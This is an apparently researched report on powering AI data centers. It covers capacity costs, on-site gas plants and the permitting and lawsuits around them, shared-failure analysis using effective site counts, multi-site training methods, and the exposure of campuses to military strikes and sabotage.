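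A deeper problem, according to Sofi, is that no institution has authority over both the demand forecasts that enter the wholesale market and the retail bills that pay for the resulting capacity. If PJM buys capacity in 2026 for a campus that its developer cancels in 2027, somebody has already committed to paying for that capacity. PJM now screens requests for duplicates and projects unlikely to proceed, which should help.

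In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff that requires new data centers in AEP's territory to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. This discourages companies from requesting power for speculative projects. Anyone judging a campus should ask about its minimum payments, its exit fee and the security behind them, because a company set up for a single project may have few assets if the project fails.

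The same gap affects PJM's special purchase of new capacity. In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors urged PJM to buy new power plants and charge data centers for them. PJM filed its plan that summer. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM believes the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. PJM can charge a utility for the new plants, but only the state can stop the utility from spreading that charge across every household.

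The White House wants AI campuses built quickly, but it has to weigh that goal against wartime production, because the campuses and arms factories could need the same power. Sofi cites an estimate that PJM's region has 55% of American titanium capacity, 50% of aluminum capacity and 31% of steel capacity. The same region has 48.5 GW of planned data centers, equal to about 30% of its peak demand in the summer of 2025.

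### Do private plants spare the grid?

Developers of on-site gas have a good reply to the complaint about bills. An islanded campus adds nothing to PJM's demand forecast, needs no new transmission lines and doesn't affect the capacity price. Its owner also bears the loss if the campus closes early.

Critics answer that a private plant still competes with the grid for gas, turbines and workers. This objection is much stronger for some of these than for others.

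The argument that campuses take generating equipment from the grid is strong for large turbines, which are so scarce that a campus buying one leaves a utility without it. Many developers instead use smaller machines, which compete less with the grid because utilities buy them less often, but these usually pollute more than a modern combined-cycle plant. Fuel cells partly avoid this trade-off between competing for equipment and polluting more.

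The effect on gas is still small. The 4 to 5 GW now running on site would use about 1% of American gas production even at full output. If developers built all 97 GW that Cleanview had counted by August and ran it at full output, the plants would use about a fifth, which would probably raise prices for homes and grid power plants. The competition for workers is harder to measure. Electricians, welders and pipefitters can work on either kind of plant, so the effect will be greatest where several projects start at once.

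At least at its present scale, on-site gas is therefore better for other customers than a contract for an existing reactor. It is worse for the people who live next to it, and much of the opposition has come from them.

### A pipeline and a permit in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, needs a pipeline and an air permit for its 2,450 MW plant, and different officials control each.

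New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused in March 2026 to let the company Energy Transfer route part of the pipeline across state trust land. In July she refused to reconsider (Schulz 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). Her reasons were environmental concerns and the small amount of revenue the state would receive (D’Ammassa 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*).

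Her refusal may not be final. Energy Transfer has asked FERC to approve the pipeline, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that companies with FERC's approval can take the land they need, even from a state. Energy Transfer could also choose another route.

The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, argued in October that FERC had wrongly left the campus's emissions out of its environmental assessment, since "this pipeline has no reason to exist other than to provide fuel" for the campus. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*, quotes him comparing FERC's approach to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring its exhaust. His objection is sensible, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one they are approving. Torrez would therefore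 have to persuade a court that the campus and its pipeline are one project.

Environmental groups went to the state courts instead, alleging a lack of due process. *New Mexico pressed pause* (Brown, 2026) reports that the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the air permit and a permit for a water well. On September 17, the court unanimously lifted the pause on the air permit and rejected the groups' challenge, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026). The court case therefore delayed the developers by only weeks.

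In November the developers joined the state in asking to delay the public hearing on the permit. Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, describes this as their first request to slow the timetable and notes that buildings already on the site had no power. Because the gas was delayed until 2027, an early permit would have been of limited use.

Carbon emissions explain much of the opposition. The campus could emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as Albuquerque (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). An AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News estimates that the 97 GW of on-site plants planned nationwide would emit more than 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, as much as 46 million gasoline cars. That is about a seventh of what American power plants now emit. The estimate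 is reasonable for the full 97 GW, but developers may never build most of it.

### Generators without permits in New Jersey

Enforcement was the central issue in Vineland, New Jersey. DataOne, which is building the campus there for Nebius, first applied for an air permit for more than 30 large gas engines, but state officials found several deficiencies. DataOne withdrew the application in May 2026 and switched its plans to fuel cells, according to Simon (2026), in *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*.

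Meanwhile, the campus was running 62 other gas generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer, without a permit. The first 16 started in October 2025, and all 62 had run by June 2026. The state says its inspectors did not detect any during a visit in December and first found them on July 29, 2026. By then the generators had run for more than 46,000 hours in total, according to a letter from DataOne to the state that Simon (2026) reports in *REVEALED*. Residents had filed more than 100 noise complaints since March.

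Xiaomeng Jin, a Rutgers University scientist whom Simon consulted, estimated that the generators had emitted about 140 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and aggravate asthma. At full use they could emit more than 1,500 tons a year. New Jersey treats any site that could emit more than 25 tons as a major source, which needs an extensive review and the best available pollution controls before construction starts. DataOne argued that the generators did not need permits, but it has agreed to apply for them.

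The state fined DataOne $1.07 million, which officials called "by far the largest" action against a data center in New Jersey, according to Marcellus Drilling News (2026), in *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine*. The fine was still small for the business. The 62 generators total about 123 MW, or about 2 MW each, so 46,000 generator-hours at full output would produce roughly 91,000 megawatt-hours. At the rental prices given earlier, that much power would support about $100 million of computing. Even if the generators mostly ran at half output, the fine was around 2% of the revenue.

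The state also let the generators run for another 45 days, as Outrider's *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal* reports. To deter illegal generation, a regulator needs the power to shut a plant down quickly, or fines that rise with each megawatt-hour. The permit review affected the design more than the fine did, since DataOne switched from engines to a cleaner technology after officials rejected parts of its application.

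### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

Private citizens can sue over air pollution even when regulators choose not to act. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI under the federal Clean Air Act. According to Jones (2026), *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, they allege that xAI installed and ran 27 gas turbines at Southaven for Colossus 2 without the required permits or the best available pollution controls. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the facility allegedly emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, each year. The alleged nitrogen oxides emissions are more than three times the maximum that Vineland's generators could emit.

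The Justice Department sided with xAI in the NAACP pollution suit, asking to join the case and claiming the power to end it. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but ruled that it could not dismiss the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30, she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the suit.

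Mississippi had let the first turbines run without a permit for up to a year because they were temporary. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Brown as finding, in the second ruling, that the turbines are "not 'mobile sources'" under the state's federally approved air rules. Opponents in other states will probably use that finding against companies that put turbines on trailers to avoid a permit, although courts there need not follow it.

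Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The suit could still end in large penalties or an order to stop the turbines, but xAI gained more than a year of power during the dispute. In seeking to pause the case, xAI has also told a federal appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting. If the court accepts that argument, other AI companies with defense contracts could try it too.

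An NAACP victory over the temporary turbines would not automatically cancel the permit for the permanent plant, which Mississippi approved in March 2026.

### Moratoriums, votes and a Senate inquiry

Local governments can pause new applications or refuse to rezone land. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year pause on data centers after residents fought a project near the city's water wells. Less than three months after the April 2026 defense determinations, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. In her order, she said the pause would keep New Yorkers from paying for infrastructure to serve customers who might never arrive.

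A moratorium is most effective against a project that has not yet bought land. A developer with several possible sites can build elsewhere, and a moratorium in one state does not lower capacity prices that a neighboring state's campuses have raised. A moratorium can still be expensive for a company that has ordered turbines for a particular site.

Polls and elections suggest that opposition to data centers is broad, but they are weaker evidence of how many votes it changes. In a 2025 survey by the news outlet Heatmap, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. That November, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission with about 60% of the vote, in a state that Donald Trump had carried a year earlier. Rising electricity bills dominated the campaign, but Georgians were also paying for an expensive new nuclear plant, and turnout was low. New Jersey and Virginia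 also elected governors who had campaigned on electricity costs.

How candidates acted in 2026 is better evidence that the politics matter. Hochul announced her moratorium in the year she faced re-election. Garcia Richard twice refused Project Jupiter's pipeline while seeking higher office, and by October she was the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor. Apparently neither thought that resisting a large AI project would lose them votes. The White House also treated electricity bills as an election issue, asking companies for the ratepayer pledge eight months before the midterms. Developers who will need approvals over several years should therefore plan for a change of governor or commissioner.

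Congress has played a smaller part. According to Cleanview, the Senate asked Thomas for a briefing on his February report and then opened an inquiry into many of the companies he had named. Senators can embarrass a company or obtain documents that local officials lack the power to demand, but they can't revoke a state air permit. Congress would have to pass a new law to stop a project directly.

### What Washington can override

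Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run, or grid companies to make temporary connections, during a war or an electricity emergency. An emergency can be a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power plants or fuel. An order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. A company is not liable for breaking an environmental limit if obeying the order required it.

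The Trump administration has used this power mainly to keep old plants open. In May 2025 it ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open days before its planned closure, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. The plant's owner reported a net cost of $80 million by the end of September that year, which FERC allowed it to recover from customers across much of the Midwest. The Energy Department issued a similar order for two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania. Such orders ease a shortage immediately, but they shift the cost of keeping capacity for growing demand onto customers in several states.

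During Winter Storm Fern, the secretary used the same section to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers. A campus owner should therefore not assume that its diesel generators will always be available to it, or that a plant next door will always serve the campus first. An islanded plant is harder to call on because it has no line to carry its power to the grid.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industries that national defense depends on. In April 2026 Trump issued two determinations under its section 303. In the first, according to Sofi, he found that an overstretched grid increasingly endangers the country's defense. In the second he blamed slow regulation, risky financing and market obstacles for delaying large energy projects that the military depends on. Such findings let the government use purchases, purchase commitments and other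 financial support to expand production, if Congress has provided the money.

The determinations could ease the shortage of transformers and turbines, but they do not replace a state air permit, approve a pipeline route or settle how a utility divides its costs. A developer who cites them as proof that a campus will go ahead should be able to name the federal contract or loan that came with them.

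## Finding the failures that many campuses share

A single event can stop all of a company's campuses, even if they are in three different states, when they all burn gas from the same field or need parts from the same factory. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and building more campuses does not protect against it if the new ones depend on the same thing. To find such failures, an analyst has to group the campuses in several ways, by region, fuel, equipment, owner and lender, and count the separate groups each time.

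### The effective number of sites

A simple count treats a small site and a huge one as equals. A better measure is the effective number of sites, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is one site's share of the developer's computing capacity. Ten equal sites count as ten. If one of the ten holds 90% of the capacity and the others split the rest, they count as only 1.2. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to judge how concentrated a market is.

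Suppose a developer has 50%, 30% and 20% of its compute at three campuses. The squares of these shares add up to 0.38, so the developer has about 1/0.38, or 2.6, effective sites. If the first two campuses rely on the same gas basin, a geological area with many gas fields, the analyst adds their shares before squaring. The sum is then 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, so the developer has about 1/0.68, or 1.5, effective fuel sources.

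Concentration makes large losses much more common without changing the average loss. If each campus independently lost power 1% of the time, the two larger ones would be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a shared gas supply caused all their outages, that would rise to about 88 hours, though the developer would still lose 1% of its compute on average.

The measure also treats every failure as total, which is usually too pessimistic for a gas basin. Recent winter storms cut Appalachian production without stopping it, so it helps to estimate how much of a shared supply could plausibly fail at once.

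### Regions, gas basins and pipelines

In Thomas's June count, five states held 83% of announced on-site capacity. If they had equal shares, that would amount to only about seven effective states, and Texas has far more than an equal share. Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* reports figures from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, including 40 GW of planned Texas gas plants that will stay off the state's grid and supply data centers directly. That is about 44% of Cleanview's 90 GW, which lowers the number of effective states to about four. This figure is rough because the two trackers counted several months apart and by different rules.

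Dividing the projects by state can also hide a shared fuel source. *"Behind-the-Meter" AI Projects Surge in U.S.*, the National Association of Manufacturers' summary of Cleanview's February count, lists Texas, New Mexico, Pennsylvania, Utah and Wyoming as the main hosts and links them to nearby gas supplies. Texas and New Mexico share the Permian Basin, so a company with one campus in each may still have a single fuel source. Texas also has several other basins, so two campuses there may draw on different ones. Cleanview's public summary gives shares by state but not by basin, so an analyst would need the gas contracts to tell which campuses share a source.

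Campuses may also share a pipeline company. Energy Transfer, for example, is due to supply both Project Jupiter in New Mexico and the Nexus Hubbard campus. A dispute with the company could affect both projects, but a broken compressor would affect both only if they used the same line. A map of the pipes and compressor stations is therefore more useful than a list of suppliers.

### Makers of generators and transformers

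Caterpillar supplies 33% of the on-site generating equipment in Cleanview's June analysis, including its engines and the turbines made by its subsidiary Solar Turbines. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, supplies 14%. If no other maker has a larger share than Bloom, there are between five and eight effective makers, meaning supply is as concentrated as if that many makers had equal shares.

These percentages probably cover only part of the market. Thomas found 8.8 GW of permitted Caterpillar machines. If those make up Caterpillar's 33%, the whole sample is about 27 GW. Bloom's 14% would then be about 3.7 GW, and Project Jupiter alone would account for two-thirds of that. Losing that troubled project would sharply reduce Bloom's share.

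Sharing a manufacturer creates less risk of a simultaneous breakdown than these figures suggest, because Caterpillar's engines and turbines have different designs. A defect in one model would leave the others running. But a strike at a parts factory or a shortage of trained mechanics could delay repairs to several models at once. An analyst should therefore group campuses by model when assessing the risk of breakdowns and by manufacturer when assessing the risk of slow repairs.

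Large turbines come from even fewer companies. Jaffe (2026), an energy writer for the training company EUCI, gives backlogs of 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Based on their shares of the combined backlog, there are about 2.5 effective makers. The true effective number is slightly higher because the list omits smaller manufacturers.

GE Vernova reported that its backlog of gas turbine orders and reserved production slots rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025 and reached 116 GW by July. In the quarter before that, the company signed 20 GW of new agreements and shipped 3 GW. It planned to be producing 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Utility Dive. At that rate, the backlog would take nearly six years to clear, which fits the 2031 delivery dates reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to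 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). At 3 GW a quarter, it would take almost ten years.

A turbine backlog delays new plants and could leave a campus without a replacement for years after a fire, but it cannot stop a turbine that is already running. Smaller machines usually arrive in one to four years, Power 107 reports, but burn 30 to 50% more gas per megawatt-hour. Orders for gas turbines had begun to slow by October, according to *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026). This may eventually shorten the wait, but existing orders fill the next few years.

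Transformers could be a more widespread weakness because every large campus needs them, even one with no grid connection. Power 107 reports that transformer delays are forcing developers to change their plans, but Cleanview's market shares cover only generating equipment. GE Vernova has also bought the transformer maker Prolec GE and agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes high-voltage equipment. A developer that avoids the turbine backlog by waiting for a grid connection could therefore still end up depending on GE Vernova.

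A company can reduce this risk by using the same transformer design at several campuses, so that one spare can serve them all. But a flaw in the design would then affect every campus. For a large transformer that takes years to replace, having the shared spare is probably worth the risk of a design flaw.

### Reactor owners, lenders and tenants

Constellation has 53% of the nuclear capacity in the main AI deals, or about 5.7 of 10.9 GW. That total covers existing output, uprates and restarts, but leaves out reactors not yet built and Oracle's unspecified share of Point Beach. Vistra has 24%, Talen 18% and NextEra, which owns Duane Arnold, 6%. Ownership is about as concentrated as it would be with 2.7 owners of equal size.

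Most of this power reaches the campuses over the grid, and a reactor can keep running if its owner goes bankrupt. So although the concentration gives Constellation bargaining power, it is weaker evidence that several campuses could lose electricity at the same time. Shared reactor designs and fuel suppliers are more relevant to that risk.

A financial crisis could affect campuses in every state, whatever fuel they use. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to borrow or use their savings, so a loss of confidence in AI could delay many projects at once. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

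Shared tenants link campuses in a similar way. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had leased on-site power equal to almost 30% of all the capacity that had at least a permit. If either company stopped paying, several developers could lose their main source of income at the same time.

A new tenant can sometimes take over. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft then arranged to use 900 MW next to the existing campus, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). But demand was strong then, and a developer would find it much harder to replace a tenant in a general downturn.

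### The seven Stargate sites

Stargate is a useful test because Epoch AI gives the size, state, power source and chip owner for all seven American sites. The sites are due to draw about 9.6 GW in total when complete, counting the small Ohio site at its upper limit of 0.3 GW. The table groups this capacity in six ways.

| Grouped by | Number of groups | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
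| Campus | 7 | 23% | 6.0 |
| Site developer | 6 | 34% | 4.5 |
| State | 5 | 46% | 3.3 |
| Main power source | 4 | 56% | 2.4 |
| Chip owner | 2 | 84% | 1.4 |
| User | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |

The figure for power sources is based on the assumptions that Abilene, Shackelford County and Project Jupiter all burn gas from the Permian Basin, as their locations suggest, and that the Wisconsin and Michigan sites share one source, because both are in the region of MISO, a grid operator for much of the central United States. The Ohio site is in the region of PJM, another grid operator. The remaining site, in Milam County, Texas, will have its own power plant of unknown type. If that plant also burns Permian gas, the figure falls to 1.8. The table doesn't include Abilene's grid connection, which would reduce the effect of a gas failure there.

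These figures describe the finished program. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that all eight buildings at Abilene were running by November 1, with 824 MW of IT power, while Shackelford County was only about to start in September. Stargate's effective number of sites is therefore close to one at present. OpenAI also rents capacity elsewhere, so its total computing capacity is less concentrated.

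Estimates of a site's size don't have to be very accurate for this method to work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Project Jupiter were 1.4 times its estimated size, Stargate's effective number of campuses would fall only from 6.0 to 5.5. Overlooking a shared gas supply would distort the result much more.

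The same calculation is harder for the whole industry. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, and the five largest have 28% of it. No other site can be larger than the fifth, so the effective number of sites is between about 22 and 45. Public totals don't show how many gas basins or pipelines supply those sites.

The data have other gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its data cover 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Smaller sites are the hardest to find. Site sizes also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, and the newest count puts it at 1,246 MW.

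It can also be hard to tell who uses a campus. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a Memphis campus owned by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. An analyst who grouped sites only by owner would miss Anthropic's dependence on power there. Companies often keep such arrangements secret, so a government may need legal powers to obtain a complete list of them.

### Does co-location add to the problem?

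Campuses that take power from the grid also share a weakness, as the mass disconnection in Virginia in July 2026 showed. Defenders of co-location could therefore argue that a dedicated plant only makes an existing dependence easier to see.

Campuses with contracted nuclear power depend on the grid like any other customer. A campus wired directly to a reactor still depends on the grid, and also depends on the reactor.

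An islanded gas campus relies on a single fuel and cannot draw on the grid's other sources when its pipeline fails, but it can keep running through a grid blackout. A company can benefit from this difference by putting some of its campuses on the grid and some on their own gas. Splitting its compute evenly between them gives it two effective power sources, while moving everything to islanded plants in one basin leaves it with only one.

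Access to gas also affects where companies build. The top five states hold 37 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's count, while the top five in Cleanview's hold 83% of announced on-site capacity. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI counts sites, including some abroad, while Cleanview counts planned gigawatts. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the search for gas is making the industry more geographically concentrated.

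On-site gas may also encourage companies to build larger campuses. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argued that companies would divide training among smaller sites because several gigawatts are hard to find in one place. At the time, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. GW Ranch alone is now planned to deliver 5 GW. If such projects succeed, companies will have less reason to divide training among sites.

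### Training one model at distant sites

Developers can reply that losing one campus matters less if a single training run uses several. In the simplest method, called data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model, and the sites divide every batch of data among themselves as the chips within one campus do.

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW training run of this kind, with data centers beside 23 existing gas plants across the eastern United States. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and each batch would take about five seconds to process. To add less than 5% to that time, the sites would have to exchange their results in under a quarter of a second.

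Light would need about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through the fiber. Sending the data at 6 million gigabits per second would take about another 190 milliseconds, so the exchange would just fit in the time available. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers. A 100-day training run would take at most five extra days. If these estimates are right, neither the cost nor the loss of speed is a serious obstacle.

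But the plan would do little to diversify the power supply. All 23 sites depend on gas plants in the same half of the country, and those plants have spare capacity because they stand idle except when demand is high. In a severe cold spell, the region could need many of them at once.

Ordinary data parallelism also requires every site to finish each step. If each of the 23 sites were available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all would be available at once only 97.7% of the time. Unless the software could continue without a missing site, the run would be stopped for about 2.3 days in every 100. Spreading the work would reduce the harm from losing a site permanently, but it would make short interruptions more common.

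A newer family of methods, DiLoCo, avoids much of this by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging changes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker, Nedelkoski and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier projects used it for models with up to 10 billion parameters and cut communication by a factor of up to 500. The original version still made fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google version that removes the wait. It divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece at each step. A central program combines the changes from the sites that are ready, and the others catch up later.

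The Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the chips in one data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same distant sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues admit this comparison is somewhat contrived, because they used only the minimum network capacity available and a company planning a large run would reserve more.

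Their simulations give a better idea of the network each method needs. The table shows the capacity, in gigabits per second, for a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers with one-second training steps. The percentages are the share of time the chips spend calculating instead of waiting for data.

| Method | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 85 | 183 | 391 |
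| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with compressed updates | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

With five-second steps, decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.59 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. If that requirement grows in proportion to model size, Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need about 8,500 gigabits per second. That is about 1/700 of the capacity in Epoch AI's design, although the two designs aim for slightly different speeds.

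Douillard and colleagues compressed each value in an update from 16 bits to 4 with almost no loss of quality, but at 2 bits the model's error was 32% higher. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, found that a small language model tolerated even 1 bit early in training. Four bits is safer to plan around, because Reddy's language-model tests stopped long before training was complete.

Short breaks in the network seem tolerable as well. In Reddy's simulations of a very small model, missing 2% of the exchanges raised the final error by 0.8%, which was within the margin of uncertainty. Missing about a fifth to a quarter of the exchanges raised the error by 6.7% when the breaks were short and 15.9% when they were long. The result for long breaks is more relevant here because power failures can last for days.

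In Google's tests of multi-site training, models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as those trained in the ordinary way. Frontier models are far larger. Llama 4 Behemoth, Epoch AI's example of a large model with known details, has 2 trillion parameters. The published tests therefore make multi-site training plausible at the frontier but do not prove that it works equally well there.

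Companies already use several sites for large runs, but those sites may be close together. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby data center buildings, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis describes three linked Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart, with another about 50 miles away. Sites this close protect against a fire in one building much better than against a regional storm. Greater distances are possible, since NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km (about 620 miles) apart.

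Training over the ordinary internet is a much weaker alternative to large campuses. Epoch AI considers it technically feasible at frontier scale but thinks the developers pursuing it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

Even when multi-site training works perfectly, how much it helps in an outage depends on what the sites share. Suppose the developer with 50, 30 and 20% of its compute at three campuses uses all of them for one run. If the largest campus loses power for four days, training continues at half speed and falls two days behind. If the two larger campuses share a gas supply and both stop for four days, training continues at a fifth of full speed and falls more than three days behind.

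## Judging exposure to military attack and sabotage

Unlike a storm, an attacker can choose several campuses and strike them on the same night. Until recently, attacks on data centers were mostly a theoretical worry. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a post by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental damage of war, gives a conservative count of 27 attacks as of October 17, 2026. The best-documented strikes hit cloud data centers, so judging a campus with its own power plant also requires evidence from nuclear and gas sites that have been attacked.

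### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, early in the Iran war, Iranian drone strikes damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power supplies. A customer with data in two zones should be safe if one fails, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this protection does not work when attackers damage several zones in the same region.

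The Iranian strikes on AWS data centers damaged more than their power supply. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, disrupted power delivery and water damage from firefighting. Firefighters also shut off the electricity to one burning site, including its generators, according to AWS's notices at the time, so a private power plant would not have kept that site running.

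In mid-September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or surviving copies. More than six months after the strikes, Amazon had still given no date for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers in September. Morales (2026) reports in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* that 100,000 households lost their connections and companies moved data abroad. By October 8, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

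Ukraine responded by striking three of the six data centers of Yandex, an internet company often compared to Google. Drones hit the centers in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and the Vladimir region on October 11. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely and Kaluga lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Taxi, payment and email services failed across Russia, and some people with diabetes had trouble using their glucose monitoring service.

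Yandex at first acknowledged only a power outage at one site. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reports that the company moved that site's work to its other data centers. By the third strike, Yandex had no spare capacity left. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* explains that the company had regularly practiced for the loss of one data center, but not three. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with rival companies.

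Yandex restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). About 3% of the affected cloud data was permanently lost, but customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing, The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports. By early December, users of Yandex's file storage service could access 99.99% of their files, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Buildings and machines take longer to restore. Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы*.

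These cases are a poor guide to how much a training campus would lose. A cloud site holds data belonging to thousands of customers, some of whom have no other copy, whereas a training campus can store copies of its model elsewhere. But the campus's chips are expensive and hard to replace, and a job that needs a gigawatt of chips is far harder to move to another city than a user's request to a cloud service.

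The closest comparison is Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models and which were in the data centers that Ukraine struck. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted on October 16 that the strikes would set back Russian AI, because the machines use American chips that Russia can't easily replace. Ten days later, Yandex said all three were undamaged and already in new premises, where they would soon restart (Infox.ru, *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*, 2026).

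If Yandex's account is right, it lost a few weeks of training and no chips in the strikes, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. But an operator can move a supercomputer with one or two thousand chips to another building, while the owner of a gigawatt campus would first have to find another gigawatt of power.

### What a plant next door changes

An ordinary campus depends on transmission lines and substations that are too spread out to guard completely. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. An islanded campus avoids that risk, but it puts its generators and computers in one place, where a single attack could stop both. The table compares the four designs described at the start.

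| Design | What an attack off the site could interrupt | What an attack on the site could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Co-located nuclear | The reactor's grid connection, which would probably shut the reactor too | Reactor and computers |
| Contracted nuclear | Lines and substations, though the grid may have other routes | Computers |
| Grid-connected gas | The pipeline or the lines, leaving the other | Generators and computers |
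| Islanded gas | The pipeline | Generators and computers |

Putting the computers beside their power plant matters less than it seems, because the computers are the more valuable target. An attacker who can destroy the data halls doesn't need to hit the plant. The strikes on Yandex and AWS halted computing without any attack on a power station.

The adjacent plant adds most to the risk when an attacker wants to stop a campus without striking the computers, perhaps to avoid casualties or keep the act deniable. Damage to one grid line may have little effect because power can take another route, but an islanded campus with one pipeline has no other route for its gas. A campus with both a firm grid connection and its own gas plant is the hardest of the four to cut off because the attacker has to interrupt two separate supplies.

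### Reactors under fire

American nuclear plants are far better protected than any gas plant. The NRC requires at least ten armed responders at a large plant, checks the background of anyone with unescorted access, and stages mock attacks to test the guards. Thick reinforced concrete surrounds the reactor. Gas plants face no comparable federal requirements, so their security depends mostly on their owners.

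The NRC does not require a plant's owner to defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States; that is the government's job. The plant's guards are there to stop a group of saboteurs from causing a release of radiation. They have no duty to keep electricity flowing to a customer or to protect a neighboring data center. Developers of small reactors also want smaller guard forces, arguing that their reactors could release less radioactive material. A campus owner should therefore ask which guards would protect the computers and who would pay them.

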